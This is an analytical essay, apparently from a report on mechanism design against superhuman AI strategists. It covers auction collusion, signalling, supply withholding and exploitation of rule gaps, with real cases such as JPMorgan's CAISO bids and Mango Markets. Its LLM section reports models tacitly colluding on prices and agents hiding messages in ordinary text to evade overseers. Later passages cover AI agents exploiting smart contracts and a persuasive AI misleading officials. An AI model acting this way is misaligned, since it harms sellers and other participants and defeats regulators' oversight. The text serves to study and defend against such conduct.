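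The bias came from the shopping agents, not from how the market processed messages. A customer whose agent accepts the first restaurant to reply may miss a cheaper one that replies a moment later. The agent could avoid this by collecting proposals for a few seconds and comparing them as a batch, in random order. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Until someone tests them, a seller has good reason to spend money on replying sooner that it could have spent on a better product.

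### Thinking faster about the news

In the races so far, everybody understands the signal at once and competes only to act on it. Budish and colleagues distinguish this from the older problem of trading against someone who knows more. An AI system that reads public information better than other traders falls between the two cases, because it in effect has private information until the others understand the same material.

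Suppose a drug company's shares trade at 50, and it publishes a long report on a clinical trial. A careful reader would conclude that the shares are worth 60. Pia's AI system reaches this conclusion in 2 seconds, and the next fastest trader takes 62. If the exchange holds an auction every tenth of a second, there are 600 auctions during her 60-second lead. Pia can buy in all of them from people who haven't understood the report, although her purchases will gradually push the price up. The chance that her lead matters, δ/τ capped at 1, is 100%. To remove her advantage, the exchange would have to hold auctions more than a minute apart, and waiting that long would harm traders much more than waiting a tenth of a second.

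Batching works better if several traders have equally good AI systems. They then bid against one another in the first auction after they've understood the report, and the price immediately rises close to 60, so the sellers get most of the benefit. A batch auction therefore does little about one AI system that is well ahead of the others, but it can stop evenly matched traders from wasting money on being a millionth of a second faster.

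An exchange can also stop trading before a scheduled announcement, give everyone time to read it, and reopen with a single auction. This fits Du and Zhu's result for scheduled news. The pause doesn't help with unexpected news, such as a lawsuit or an earthquake, and the exchange would have to guess how long slower readers need. No pause is long enough if the best AI finds something in the announcement that people would never notice.

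It isn't clear that designers should remove this advantage altogether. Pia's trades move the share price towards its true value a minute sooner, which may help anyone who relies on the price in that minute, whereas beating a rival by 5 millionths of a second brings almost no such benefit. But the people who sold to Pia at 50 lose just as they would in a race, and market makers who expect such losses will charge every investor more.

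### Separating the two kinds of lead

An exchange could test the theory by assigning shares at random to continuous trading or to batches of a hundredth of a second, a tenth of a second, one second or five seconds. It would need to keep records of failed messages, as Aquilina and colleagues did, and include small companies as well as large ones. The important comparison is between profits made just after prices move in another market and profits made just after a written announcement. If the theory is right, even the shortest batches will remove most of the profits that follow price movements but almost none of those that follow announcements. If investors in small companies pay more to trade under every batch length than under continuous trading, Taiwan's long interval wasn't the main problem there.

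The exchange would also need to know how large a time lead better reasoning gives. Experimenters could show a strong and a weak AI trader the same announcements and lengthen the weak one's head start until the two earned equal profits. If a few seconds were enough, an exchange could base its batch interval on that figure. If the weaker trader still lost with an hour's head start, longer batches would only delay its losses.

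## Whether participants can gain through deals outside the mechanism

Rival bidders can profit together at the seller's expense. The proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy covers only one bidder changing its bid at a time, so it doesn't rule out gains for two bidders who change their bids together and share the proceeds.

### Rings in first- and second-price auctions

Ada, Bo and Cy again value a painting at 10, 9 and 4. In a second-price auction with honest bids, Ada wins and pays 9. If Bo agrees not to bid, she pays 4, which saves 5 for the two of them to share. If Ada promises to pay Bo 2 after the sale, she gains 4 instead of 1, and he gains 2 instead of nothing. Economists call bidders who make such a deal a bidding ring.

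The ring lasts only if Bo can't do better by secretly bidding against Ada, and that depends on the format.

| | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's bid under the agreement | 10 | 4.10 |
| What she pays if Bo keeps to it | 4 | 4.10 |
| Bo's gain if he keeps to it | 2 | 2 |
| Bo's gain if he secretly outbids her | −1 | 4.80 |

Because Ada's honest bid protects the ring under the second-price rule, an explicit ring is easier to sustain in the strategy-proof format. Economists have long worried about this. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that collusion is a common topic in work on second-price auctions but less so in work on first-price auctions.

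A bidder who is paid to stay away has a reason to exaggerate how much he values the painting. Bo's absence saves Ada 5 because he would have bid 9, but it would save her only 1 if he valued the painting at 5. People who never wanted the painting may also ask for money to stay away. An AI system that estimates rivals' values well would help a ring with both problems.

A ring can avoid payments by taking turns. If similar paintings come up every week, Ada can take one and Bo the next. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) reviews the theory of such schemes and concludes that when bidders see only who won, taking turns should be easier to sustain under second-price rules. As before, the reason is that Ada bids 10 in her week, and Bo can only lose by interfering.

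### Programs that learn to bid low

Banchio and Skrzypacz's own simulations point the other way. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate Q(b) of what each possible bid b will earn, now and later. After it bids b and earns a profit of r, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(b)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(b)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{b'}Q(b')\Big].$$

Here α is the weight on new experience (0.05 in the main simulations) and γ is the weight on future profit (0.99). The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

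Two such programs bid against each other for an item worth 1 to both. They could choose any of 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95, and after each auction they learned only whether they had won. In a single auction, the equilibrium under either rule is for both to bid 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz did 1,000 runs of a million auctions under each rule. The seller's average revenue ended at 0.95 under the second-price rule and 0.24 under the first-price rule.

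The programs did not need a dominant strategy to bid competitively. The second-price auction has one, but the researchers also tested formats without one, in which the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids. The formats close to the second-price rule still produced competitive bids every time, and the share of competitive runs fell only gradually as the weight on the winner's own bid rose. When the programs started at 0.40 and experimented enough, second-price bids climbed back to the competitive level and first-price bids stayed low, so the second-price result was not just a failure to discover low bids.

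The best-supported explanation is that only the first-price rule rewards a winner for lowering its bid. Suppose both programs bid 0.20, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. One then tries 0.60. Under the second-price rule, it wins every auction at a price of 0.20 and earns 0.80. Any other bid above 0.20 would earn the same, so it has no reason to come down. Under the first-price rule, it earns 0.40 by bidding 0.60 but 0.75 by bidding 0.25, so it learns to win by as little as possible. When the two programs next settle on equal bids, those bids tend to be low. The researchers could also produce low bids under the second-price rule by making the programs try low bids more often.

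Bids in the first-price auction rose close to the competitive level when the seller told each bidder the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, a program can work out what every other bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. Google began giving buyers this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format.

It is debatable whether these programs colluded. They kept no record of past auctions, so they couldn't punish a rival for bidding high. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs that set prices and remember past prices do learn to punish price cuts, which keeps prices above the competitive level. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, prefers the term "bid suppression", because a program that stops experimenting too soon can cause the same revenue shortfall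 as one that has learned to retaliate.

The March 2026 version of Rawat's paper also casts doubt on any general ranking of the formats. Rawat varied many features of the auctions at once, across several kinds of bidding program. With Q-learning and fixed values, the format hardly mattered. With contextual bandits, which also use information about each auction, the second-price rule earned more. With programs that spread a limited budget over many auctions, as real advertising software does, the first-price rule earned more. In the experiments without budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than anything else.

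None of these programs could have formed a ring, because they couldn't talk to each other, pay each other or remember whose turn it was. A superhuman strategist could do all three, and in that case the second-price rule is the one that protects the ring's agreement. The simulations are good evidence about simple advertising software, but a seller who expects much more capable bidders has little reason to rely on these results when choosing a format.

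### Language models and traders that plan

Language models more closely resemble the bidders a seller might fear. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in a repeated market and bid in repeated first-price auctions with two bidders. The pricing agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. The same pattern appeared in the auctions, where bids stayed low even though the bidders learned after each auction the lowest bid that would have won. That information had made Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs bid competitively, but it may not have the same effect on a bidder that sees the advantage of keeping prices low, as opposed to one that drifts into doing so.

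Language models can also communicate without an overseer noticing. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which agents hid messages inside ordinary text. A ban on discussing bids is hard to enforce against agents that can do this while appearing to discuss delivery dates.

Traders in financial markets can also reach tacit agreements. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at 50 is worth 60, and that every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by 1. If each buys the amount that earns it the most given what the other buys, each buys about 3,330 shares. The price rises to about 56.70, and each gains about 11,100. If each bought only 2,500, the price would stop at 55 and each would gain 12,500. But either could then gain about 14,100 by buying 3,750 while the other still bought 2,500.

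Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that Q-learning programs in a simulated market learn to hold back without any agreement or communication. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two ways this happens. When other people's trades cause little random movement in the price, the programs can use the price to detect heavy buying. If it rises too far, they all trade aggressively for a while to punish whoever bought too much. When random movement is large, the price is useless for this, but the programs still learn to avoid aggressive trading after a few bad results. Goldstein calls the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases the price reflects less of what the traders know, just as it stops at 55 instead of 56.70 in the example. The programs competed more when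 the amount of random movement was between these two cases.

The follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gave the programs the ability to plan. The simulated market includes investors who buy when prices have been rising. Informed traders could buy together, let these investors push the price well above the share's true value, and then sell to them. This is hard to coordinate because each trader wants to sell before the others once the bubble is large, and because the others have little way to punish a trader who spoils the plan early, before there is a bubble. When enough investors were chasing rising prices, the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating. Goldstein reports that the programs without planning didn't use this strategy. This is some evidence that better reasoning leads to more ambitious tacit deals, but it comes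 entirely from simulations, and the researchers have no data on which algorithms real traders use.

### Bids that carry messages

Companies have sometimes reached an understanding through the bids themselves. Klemperer describes an example from an American spectrum auction in 1996 and 1997, in which many licences were sold through rising bids. US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that it was being outbid because of Rochester, and it gave up on that licence. US West paid nothing for the threat, because McLeod then outbid it in Iowa.

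In 1999, the German government auctioned ten blocks of spectrum and required every new bid to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. T-Mobil, Mannesmann's only serious rival, took this as an offer to split the spectrum equally at 20 million per megahertz. It bid 20 million on the cheaper five blocks and did not bid on the other five, and the auction ended after two rounds.

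A seller can stop bidders from signalling through the final digits of their bids, as they did in the American case, by making them choose from a short list of round amounts. That wouldn't have stopped Mannesmann, which signalled through the size of its bids. To prevent both, the seller has to hide who bid what until the sale is over, but bidders then lose information that helps them judge what the licences are worth. AI bidders would need even less of a code, since two copies of one model could each work out how the other would read an unusual bid.

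### Buying up the other sellers

The US incentive auction of 2016 and 2017 shows how participants can make a side deal openly and in advance. The government wanted to buy broadcasting licences from television stations and resell the airwaves to mobile companies. It offered each station a price that fell from round to round. A station could withdraw at any time and stay on the air, in which case the government had to find it a channel. Once the government could no longer fit a station in, that station's price stopped falling and it sold its licence at that price. Staying in until the price fell to the station's value was a dominant strategy for an owner with only one station, but many owners had more than one.

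Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) explain the weakness in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* with an example of three stations and one remaining channel. In round numbers, Uma owns stations worth 1 and 3 to her, Vic owns one worth 5 to him, and the price starts at 9 and falls. If both are honest, Vic withdraws when the price reaches 5 and takes the channel. Uma sells both stations for 5 each and gains 4 + 2 = 6. If she instead withdraws the station worth 3 at the start, it takes the only channel, and her other station and Vic's both sell for 9. Uma then gains 8, and the government pays 18 instead of 10 for the same number of licences. The channel also goes to a station worth 3 instead of the one worth 5.

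If P is the starting price, p is the price with honest bidding and v is the value of the station she withholds, this pays whenever

$$P-p\;>\;p-v,$$

which here is 4 > 2. In the real auction, the government offered more for stations that reached more people or interfered with more of their neighbours. The best plan was therefore to withhold a minor station and sell a major one.

Two separate owners could have done the same thing if one paid the other. The owner of the station worth 3 would give up a gain of 2 by withdrawing early, and the owner of the station worth 1 would gain an extra 4, so a payment of 3 from the second owner to the first would leave both ahead. The auction rules banned communication between stations, but they didn't stop anyone from buying several stations beforehand. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, three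 private equity firms bought 48 stations between 2011 and 2015 for at least $380 million. They sold 19 to the government and resold another 26 soon afterwards, generally at a loss. This fits a plan to withhold stations, although the government may not have needed some of the 26.

To estimate the cost, Doraszelski and colleagues worked out what 1,670 stations were worth as businesses and simulated the auction many times, both with honest bidding and with owners who withheld stations whenever doing so was profitable.

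| Spectrum to clear | Payouts, honest bidding | Payouts, strategic bidding | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 MHz (the final amount) | $2.48 billion | $2.81 billion | $0.33 billion (13.5%) |
| 126 MHz (the original target) | $15.77 billion | $22.46 billion | $6.69 billion (42.4%) |

Owners of single stations received almost as large an increase without doing anything. Withholding about 29 stations nationwide was enough to produce the extra cost at the lower target, so the owners withholding them wouldn't have needed to coordinate much.

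The simulation's dollar figures are rough. The real auction paid out $10.1 billion for 84 MHz, more than three times what the simulation predicts. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to two simplifications. They assumed that every eligible station took part, when fewer than half did, and they let owners coordinate only their stations within the same local market. They think both simplifications make their estimate of the cost of withholding too low.

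In simulations, a modest rule cut the extra cost by 71% to 89%. It let owners withhold a minor station only if they also withheld their more important ones. The rule required the government to know who owned each station, but not to detect an agreement.

### What it costs to rule collusion out

If members of a group can pay each other, a designer has few ways to rule out every profitable deal. Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline showed in the 2000s that when each participant's type is a single number, essentially the only mechanisms that do so are those in which the seller sets prices in advance. If Bo's bid could change what Ada pays, then for some pair of values she would save more than he would lose if he changed his bid, so she could pay him to change it.

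Even a posted price fully protects against collusion only when there is enough for everyone. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) point out in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* that when goods are scarce, colluders can crowd out other buyers. Suppose the seller offers the painting at 5 and draws lots if several people want it. If only Ada and Bo enter, each has an even chance. If Cy also enters on Ada's behalf, Ada and Cy together win with probability two thirds. The seller still gets 5, but Bo's chance falls to one third.

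The protection also costs the seller revenue, since 5 is well below the 9 that honest bidding would bring in. A second-price auction with a high reserve price is a better compromise. A ring that includes every bidder pays exactly the reserve, so the auction works like a posted price. If the bidders compete instead, the seller gets more. The table assumes that values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For each number of bidders, it gives the best reserve against honest bidders, followed by the best reserve against a ring of all the bidders.

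| Bidders | Reserve | Average revenue, honest bidding | Average revenue, everyone colludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.410 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.779 | 0.715 |

With ten bidders, a reserve of 0.79 lowers the seller's revenue by about 5% when nobody colludes and raises it by 43% when all ten do. The item also goes unsold more often, because all ten values fall below the reserve about one time in eleven. And the seller has to know the distribution of values to choose the reserve, which a worst-case designer may not.

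The problem gets harder when the operator can join the deal, as a block builder can when users bid for space on a blockchain. Suppose there is room for one transaction, Ada bids 10 and Cy bids 4. If the winner pays the builder the second-highest bid, the builder can get Cy to bid 9.90 and share the extra 5.90 with him. Destroying the fee would remove this incentive, but then the builder would earn nothing from either user, so Cy could offer it a small bribe to leave Ada out.

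Hao Chung and Elaine Shi proved in 2021 that when block space is limited, no fee mechanism that ever includes a transaction can both make honesty best for each user and leave the builder and a single user with nothing to gain from a deal. This holds even if the mechanism is randomized. When block space is unlimited, such mechanisms exist, but they all give the builder zero revenue.

Kudva and colleagues try to get around the limits on posted prices by adding a prediction of who is colluding. Their mechanism, C-PoP, sells identical items to buyers who each want one. It sets a single price using only the bids of buyers predicted to be honest, and the price is never below a bid that helped to set it. Those buyers go first, and the suspected colluders can buy whatever is left at the same price. If the predictions are right, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone, and the colluders can't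 gain as a group, because their bids affect neither the price nor how many items are left for them.

The drawback is that suspects come last, however much they value the goods. Suppose a painting is priced at 6 and the seller suspects Ada, who values it at 10. If a trusted buyer values it at 7, that buyer gets it. When the predictions contain errors, truthful bidding remains best for buyers who aren't colluding, but the guarantees on total value are weaker. Kudva and colleagues conclude that missing a colluder does less damage than accusing an honest buyer. An AI that knew how the predictions worked would have a new reason to look honest, or to make a rival look guilty. *Robust Decision Making and Mechanism Design for Algorithmic Markets and Platforms*, a Berkeley dissertation, presents a related auction that combines VCG with a posted price and relies on the same kind of prediction.

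### Catching colluders instead

Most governments make collusion illegal and reward the first cartel member to confess, rather than trying to design mechanisms that prevent it. Idowu and colleagues give the example of Europe's truck manufacturers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016 for coordinating prices. MAN revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. This approach doesn't reduce efficiency when nobody colludes, and it lets the seller keep an auction that otherwise works well.

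*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents that control robots. Each agent pays a deposit on joining the system, and an agent that reports collusion receives a reward from the guilty agents' deposits. The informer must also put down money, which it loses if the report is false. In simulations and tests with real robots, the agents betrayed each other, and performance came close to that of a system with no collusion.

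A ring can counter rewards for informing, as Liu and colleagues recognise. Suppose Ada owes Bo 2 for staying out of the auction, and the seller offers 3 for evidence. Bo does better to report her. But if he has had to give Ada 4 as security, which he loses if anyone exposes the ring, he does better to stay quiet. Liu and colleagues keep informers anonymous, but in a ring of two, Ada would know that Bo had reported her. Leniency also works by making each member fear that another will confess first, and this may not work on copies of one model if each predicts that the other will reason as it does.

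Tacit collusion is even harder to prosecute, because there may be no agreement to confess to. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that American law has focused on secret agreements for more than a century, but learning algorithms don't need them to raise prices. Goldstein argues that the authorities may have to stop requiring evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms.

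They would then have to judge by results, which can mislead. Idowu and colleagues report that machine-learning tools can use patterns in the bids to separate rigged tenders from competitive ones, and that tools trained in one country can work in another. But those tools were trained on human cartels, and an AI ring could test its bids against the same tools before submitting them. Bids can also look rigged when they aren't. Rawat found that programs with limited budgets bid low in much the same way as programs that have learned to suppress bids, but that the two problems need opposite remedies. An authority that mistook one for the other might order a change of format that lowered revenue further.

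Detection works best against deals that leave evidence, such as payments, messages and shared ownership. A seller can also set a reserve price, which works with or without such evidence.

### Bidding with and without a private channel

Researchers could find out which format is safer by having the same language models bid for the same goods under first-price and second-price rules. The bidders would be unable to communicate in some sales, could exchange private messages in others, and could both exchange messages and make binding payments in the rest. If the theory of bidding rings is right, messages and payments should lower revenue more under the second-price rule. If low bids appear mainly under the first-price rule even when the bidders can talk, Banchio and Skrzypacz's result applies to much more capable agents than those they studied.

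The trials should include models of very different ability, some with a record of past auctions and some without, and some paired with copies of themselves. They should also test a high reserve price and a reward for informers, comparing how much each saves the seller when bidders collude with how much it costs when they are honest. For sales like the incentive auction, the agents would need time and money to buy each other out before the bidding starts. If an agent spent its budget on a rival's station instead of a better bid, that would show that the seller has to control ownership as well as communication.

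## Whether gaps and ambiguities in the rules can be exploited

A participant can follow every written rule and still get a result that the designer would never have agreed to. Designers write rules for the situations they have in mind. A gap is a situation the rules don't address, such as a winner who refuses to pay, and an ambiguity is wording that people can reasonably read in more than one way. To exploit either, a participant has to understand the consequences of the rules better than the people who wrote them, which a superhuman strategist is likely to do. The participant doesn't need a false name, a fast connection or a partner.

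### A bidder that defaulted down its own bids

In 1993 the Australian government sold two satellite-television licences by sealed bid. According to The Independent, most people expected bids of A$60 million to A$90 million, but the winning bids were A$212 million and A$177 million. The winners were two little-known Sydney companies, Ucom and Hi Vision.

In Varian's account, Ucom won a licence at A$212 million and then defaulted. The government turned to the second-highest bid, which was also Ucom's, and Ucom defaulted again. After four months and several defaults, it paid A$117 million, A$95 million less than its first bid. Lewyn (1994) adds in *What Price Air?* that Ucom stopped defaulting at a bid just above its closest rival's. McAfee reports in *Auction Design for the Real World* that the price of the other licence fell from A$177 million to A$77 million after similar withdrawals.

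Sources disagree on some details. The South China Morning Post's *Showdown over scandal satellite TV licences* attributes the higher bid to Hi Vision and the lower one to Ucom. Lewyn describes the defaults as deliberate, but the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993) reported that both companies admitted they couldn't raise the money by the deadline. The rules rewarded a default whether or not it was deliberate.

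Suppose Ada values a painting at 10, the winner pays its own bid, and the highest rival bid is 4. With a single bid, Ada has to guess how low she can bid and still win. If she can submit bids of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 and abandon any of them without penalty, she wins whenever a bid of 10 would have won, then defaults on the higher bids and pays 5. She no longer has to predict her rivals' bids, an advantage unavailable to rivals who submitted one honest bid.

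The missing rule was a charge for walking away. Each company had paid a submission fee of only US$341. The government then required later bidders to pay a 5% deposit, which would discourage companies with no money but not necessarily a calculated default. If a bidder forfeits D by abandoning a bid of b for a lower bid of b′, it gains

$$b-b'-D.$$

A 5% deposit on a bid of A$212 million is A$10.6 million. A bidder that forfeited this deposit and dropped straight to A$117 million would still save A$84.4 million.

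A penalty equal to the difference between the abandoned bid and the final price removes the entire gain. The bidder would pay A$117 million for the licence and A$95 million for withdrawing, which equals its original bid. The seller also needs assurance that the bidder can pay the penalty. The Australian Government's *Radiocommunications (Spectrum Licence Allocation – 500MHz Band) Determination* (1996) therefore included an eligibility payment, a deed of guarantee and provisions for default. In a 1998 spectrum auction, bidders paid A$2.7 million in withdrawal penalties, according to ACMA's *Auction summary*. Varian notes that the designers of the US spectrum auctions also learned from the 1993 sale, which had delayed pay television in Australia by at least a year.

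### Compensation for bids designed to lose money

Anyone who had asked what happens when a winner doesn't pay would have found the Australian gap. A gap is harder to find when it comes from several sensible rules acting together, as in California's electricity market.

The operator of that market buys most power a day ahead. A plant it switches on has to run at some minimum level, and the market price may not cover the cost, so the operator pays the plant the difference between its bid and its earnings. The US energy regulator's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (FERC, 2013) describes how a JPMorgan subsidiary turned such payments into a source of profit.

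JPMorgan had the right to sell the output of two old gas plants that cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run. The market price averaged $30 to $35, so the operator rarely used them. From September 2010, JPMorgan bid about $90 for the first 91 megawatt-hours from one of these plants, since the rules allowed it to ask for twice its estimated costs at minimum output. For anything above that, it bid −$30, which meant it would pay the operator to take the power. If the plant could produce another 130 megawatt-hours, the average price of the whole bid was

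$$\frac{91\times 90-130\times 30}{221}\approx \$19.$$

This was below the market price, so the operator's software scheduled the plant. On the day, JPMorgan bid slightly above the market price, and the operator usually cut the plant back to its minimum. JPMorgan bought back the cheap power it no longer had to deliver and kept the expensive part of the sale. The cut also set one factor in the compensation formula to zero, so the operator paid JPMorgan the full $90 on top of its market revenue for the same power, instead of only the difference.

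| | One plant, 22 September 2010 | Both plants, September 2010 to March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Fuel and operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
| Compensation payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 | $27.0 million |

The operator got an emergency rule change to block this strategy, but JPMorgan found others. One worked because the software planned a single day at a time. JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of one day, so the operator scheduled the plant to run until midnight. For the next day, JPMorgan bid $999 between midnight and 2 a.m. Because a power plant can't stop instantly, the operator had to buy the plant's output while it slowed down, and paid $999 when the market price was about $12.

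FERC counted 12 bidding strategies that JPMorgan used in California and the Midwest, 10 of which the company began during an investigation. FERC's staff concluded that JPMorgan could usually predict how the market software would respond because it had tested its bids and studied the results. An AI system could run far more of these tests, and if it had a copy of a market's software, it could run them without placing a bid.

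JPMorgan settled in July 2013, paying a $285 million penalty and giving up $125 million in alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. The California operator corrected its formula, recalculated past payments and expected to recover $52 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013).

In its order, FERC cited only one breach of a specific market rule. JPMorgan had told the Midwest operator that a plant needed to run for at least 20 hours at a time, when the true minimum was four. For everything else, FERC relied on a general ban on fraud and manipulation, which can cover misleading conduct as well as false statements. It argued that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", and that a regulator limited to such a list would always be responding to past schemes rather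 than new ones.

A general ban, like a deposit against false names, deters people only if the chance of detection is high enough. With JPMorgan's gain of $125 million and penalty of $285 million, that chance would have to be above about 30%, assuming a firm that is caught also loses its gain.

### When the rules are code

Programmers can write a market's rules as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically. This removes some of the ambiguity of ordinary language, because the program's instructions determine exactly what happens. Some users conclude that "code is law", meaning that anyone may do whatever the program permits. But the program can still do things its designers didn't want, and proving that the code matches its specification doesn't help if the specification fails to capture what they wanted.

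Suppose a program lends people up to half the market value of any tokens they deposit. Rex deposits 1,000 tokens worth 1 each, then spends another 1,000 buying the same token in a thin market until its price reaches 10. The program now values the deposit at 10,000 and lends him 5,000. He stops buying, the price collapses, and he never repays. Even if all the tokens become worthless, he has spent 2,000 and received 5,000. The program calculated the value of the deposit correctly, but its designers hadn't allowed for a borrower who could move the price.

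Avraham Eisenberg used a version of this trick in October 2022 to take about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had tried them in the wrong district, and acquitted him of wire fraud.

According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Subramanian found that Mango had no terms of service and that its "borrow" button created no duty to repay. He also found that Eisenberg hadn't lied about the value of his collateral, because the platform measured it. Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that borrowing ordinarily implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral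 until they repaid.

In the second case, the targets were bots that buy on Ethereum just before someone else's order and sell just after it, as the block builder did to Ola. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno lured such bots with a purchase. They then used an invalid signature to make MEV-Boost, a program most Ethereum validators use, reveal the bots' orders before the block was final. They replaced their purchase with a sale and took $25 million in 12 seconds.

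At a hearing described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors argued that the switch and the false signature were deceptions. The defence replied that the bait orders included no promise about the sequence of transactions. The first jury deadlocked, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke found no material misrepresentation and noted that the trades weren't on a regulated market with rules against this conduct.

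Neither ruling establishes that whatever the code allows is legal. Clarke said the question wasn't whether the brothers had acted morally or committed an uncharged crime. Law360's *3 Rulings Show Hurdles to Proving Market Manipulation, Fraud* (2025) explains that Subramanian treated Mango's design as relevant to what happened on that platform, but judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. FERC's order also cites a case in which the US securities regulator found that sham trades meant to earn a payment for high trading volume were fraudulent, even though no specific rule barred them. An appeals court upheld that decision.

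In all these cases, the dispute was over whether the participant had misled anyone, which depends partly on what the market has told people to expect. If a designer omits a rule, the mechanism may allow the move, and a court may have no stated expectation to enforce. A clear repayment clause in binding terms of service might have changed the Mango case, although it wouldn't have prevented the withdrawal.

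AI agents are already good at finding flaws in this kind of code. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that ten models between them exploited about half of 405 contracts that people had attacked in the past, taking $550 million in simulation. Two of the models also found two new flaws among 2,849 recent contracts, but these were worth less than $4,000. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a test called EVMbench. The best model exploited more than 70% of the flaws in the test, compared with about a third for a model from six months earlier. Stronger models have come out since.

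### Influencing which rules the regulator chooses

A strategist may also profit by getting the rules changed. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a way to do this without lobbying. Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator predicts which models they will choose under each possible set of rules and adopts the rules with the fairest predicted result. Alice then releases a new model, E, which both players may use.

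| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, before the release | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Original rules, if the regulator keeps them | | | 0.976 |
| New rules, after the release | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the original rules, Alice would use model E, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which neither Alice nor Bob uses E. Alice gains 0.03 and Bob loses 0.04 just because E is available. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

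To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues used results from 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion between 13 language models. The games came from a benchmark that they and others had built earlier to compare models, not to demonstrate this effect. They compared the outcomes before and after a new model's release more than 50,000 times. In many of these comparisons, one player gained and the other lost. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules and neither player used the new model.

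Giving the regulator the power to ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that maximised fairness, it rose from 25% to 41% of cases where the players' payoffs moved in opposite directions. A ban on E would prevent the effect in the table's example, but a regulator with only one ban may already be using it on another model. The release can then change which model the regulator bans, which rules it sets, or both. With enough bans, the effect becomes less common.

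The results come from simulations in which the regulator can predict every outcome exactly. They don't show that anyone would release a model for this purpose, because Shapira and colleagues didn't model that decision. To attack deliberately, Alice would have to predict the regulator's response and develop a model with the right abilities, which would usually cost far more than a better position in one market is worth. A company that already has several models ready could attack much more cheaply by choosing which to release and when.

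### Precise rules or room for judgement

Supporters of discretion point out that a person can stop a plan that the rules failed to anticipate. In October 2010, JPMorgan submitted bids that would have earned it about $2.5 million from the Midwest grid operator for power that took $123,000 of gas to generate. An employee of the operator noticed and overrode the software.

Adding clauses to a rulebook may not make it safer, because each new clause can interact with the old ones. The midnight strategy combined three clauses: plan one day at a time, respect the time a plant needs to slow down, and pay the plant its bid price while it slows. A rulebook with 20 clauses has 1,140 possible combinations of three, and one with 40 clauses has 9,880. Most are harmless, but people can't check them all, and an AI system can check many more.

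Opponents reply that discretion can be exploited too. California's grid operator could order a plant to run outside the automated market when the grid needed it. In 2012 JPMorgan waited for notice of such an order and then raised the price of the plant's power from under $50 to $1,000.

Officials can also be misled. When the operator's market monitor asked about the bids in 2011, JPMorgan's staff said they wanted the plants to run and respond to market prices, and didn't mention the compensation payments. A persuasive AI system might give a more convincing explanation for every suspicious bid. Officials may also cause problems themselves, since an operator who can cancel results after seeing the bids can favour its friends or hold out for a better price.

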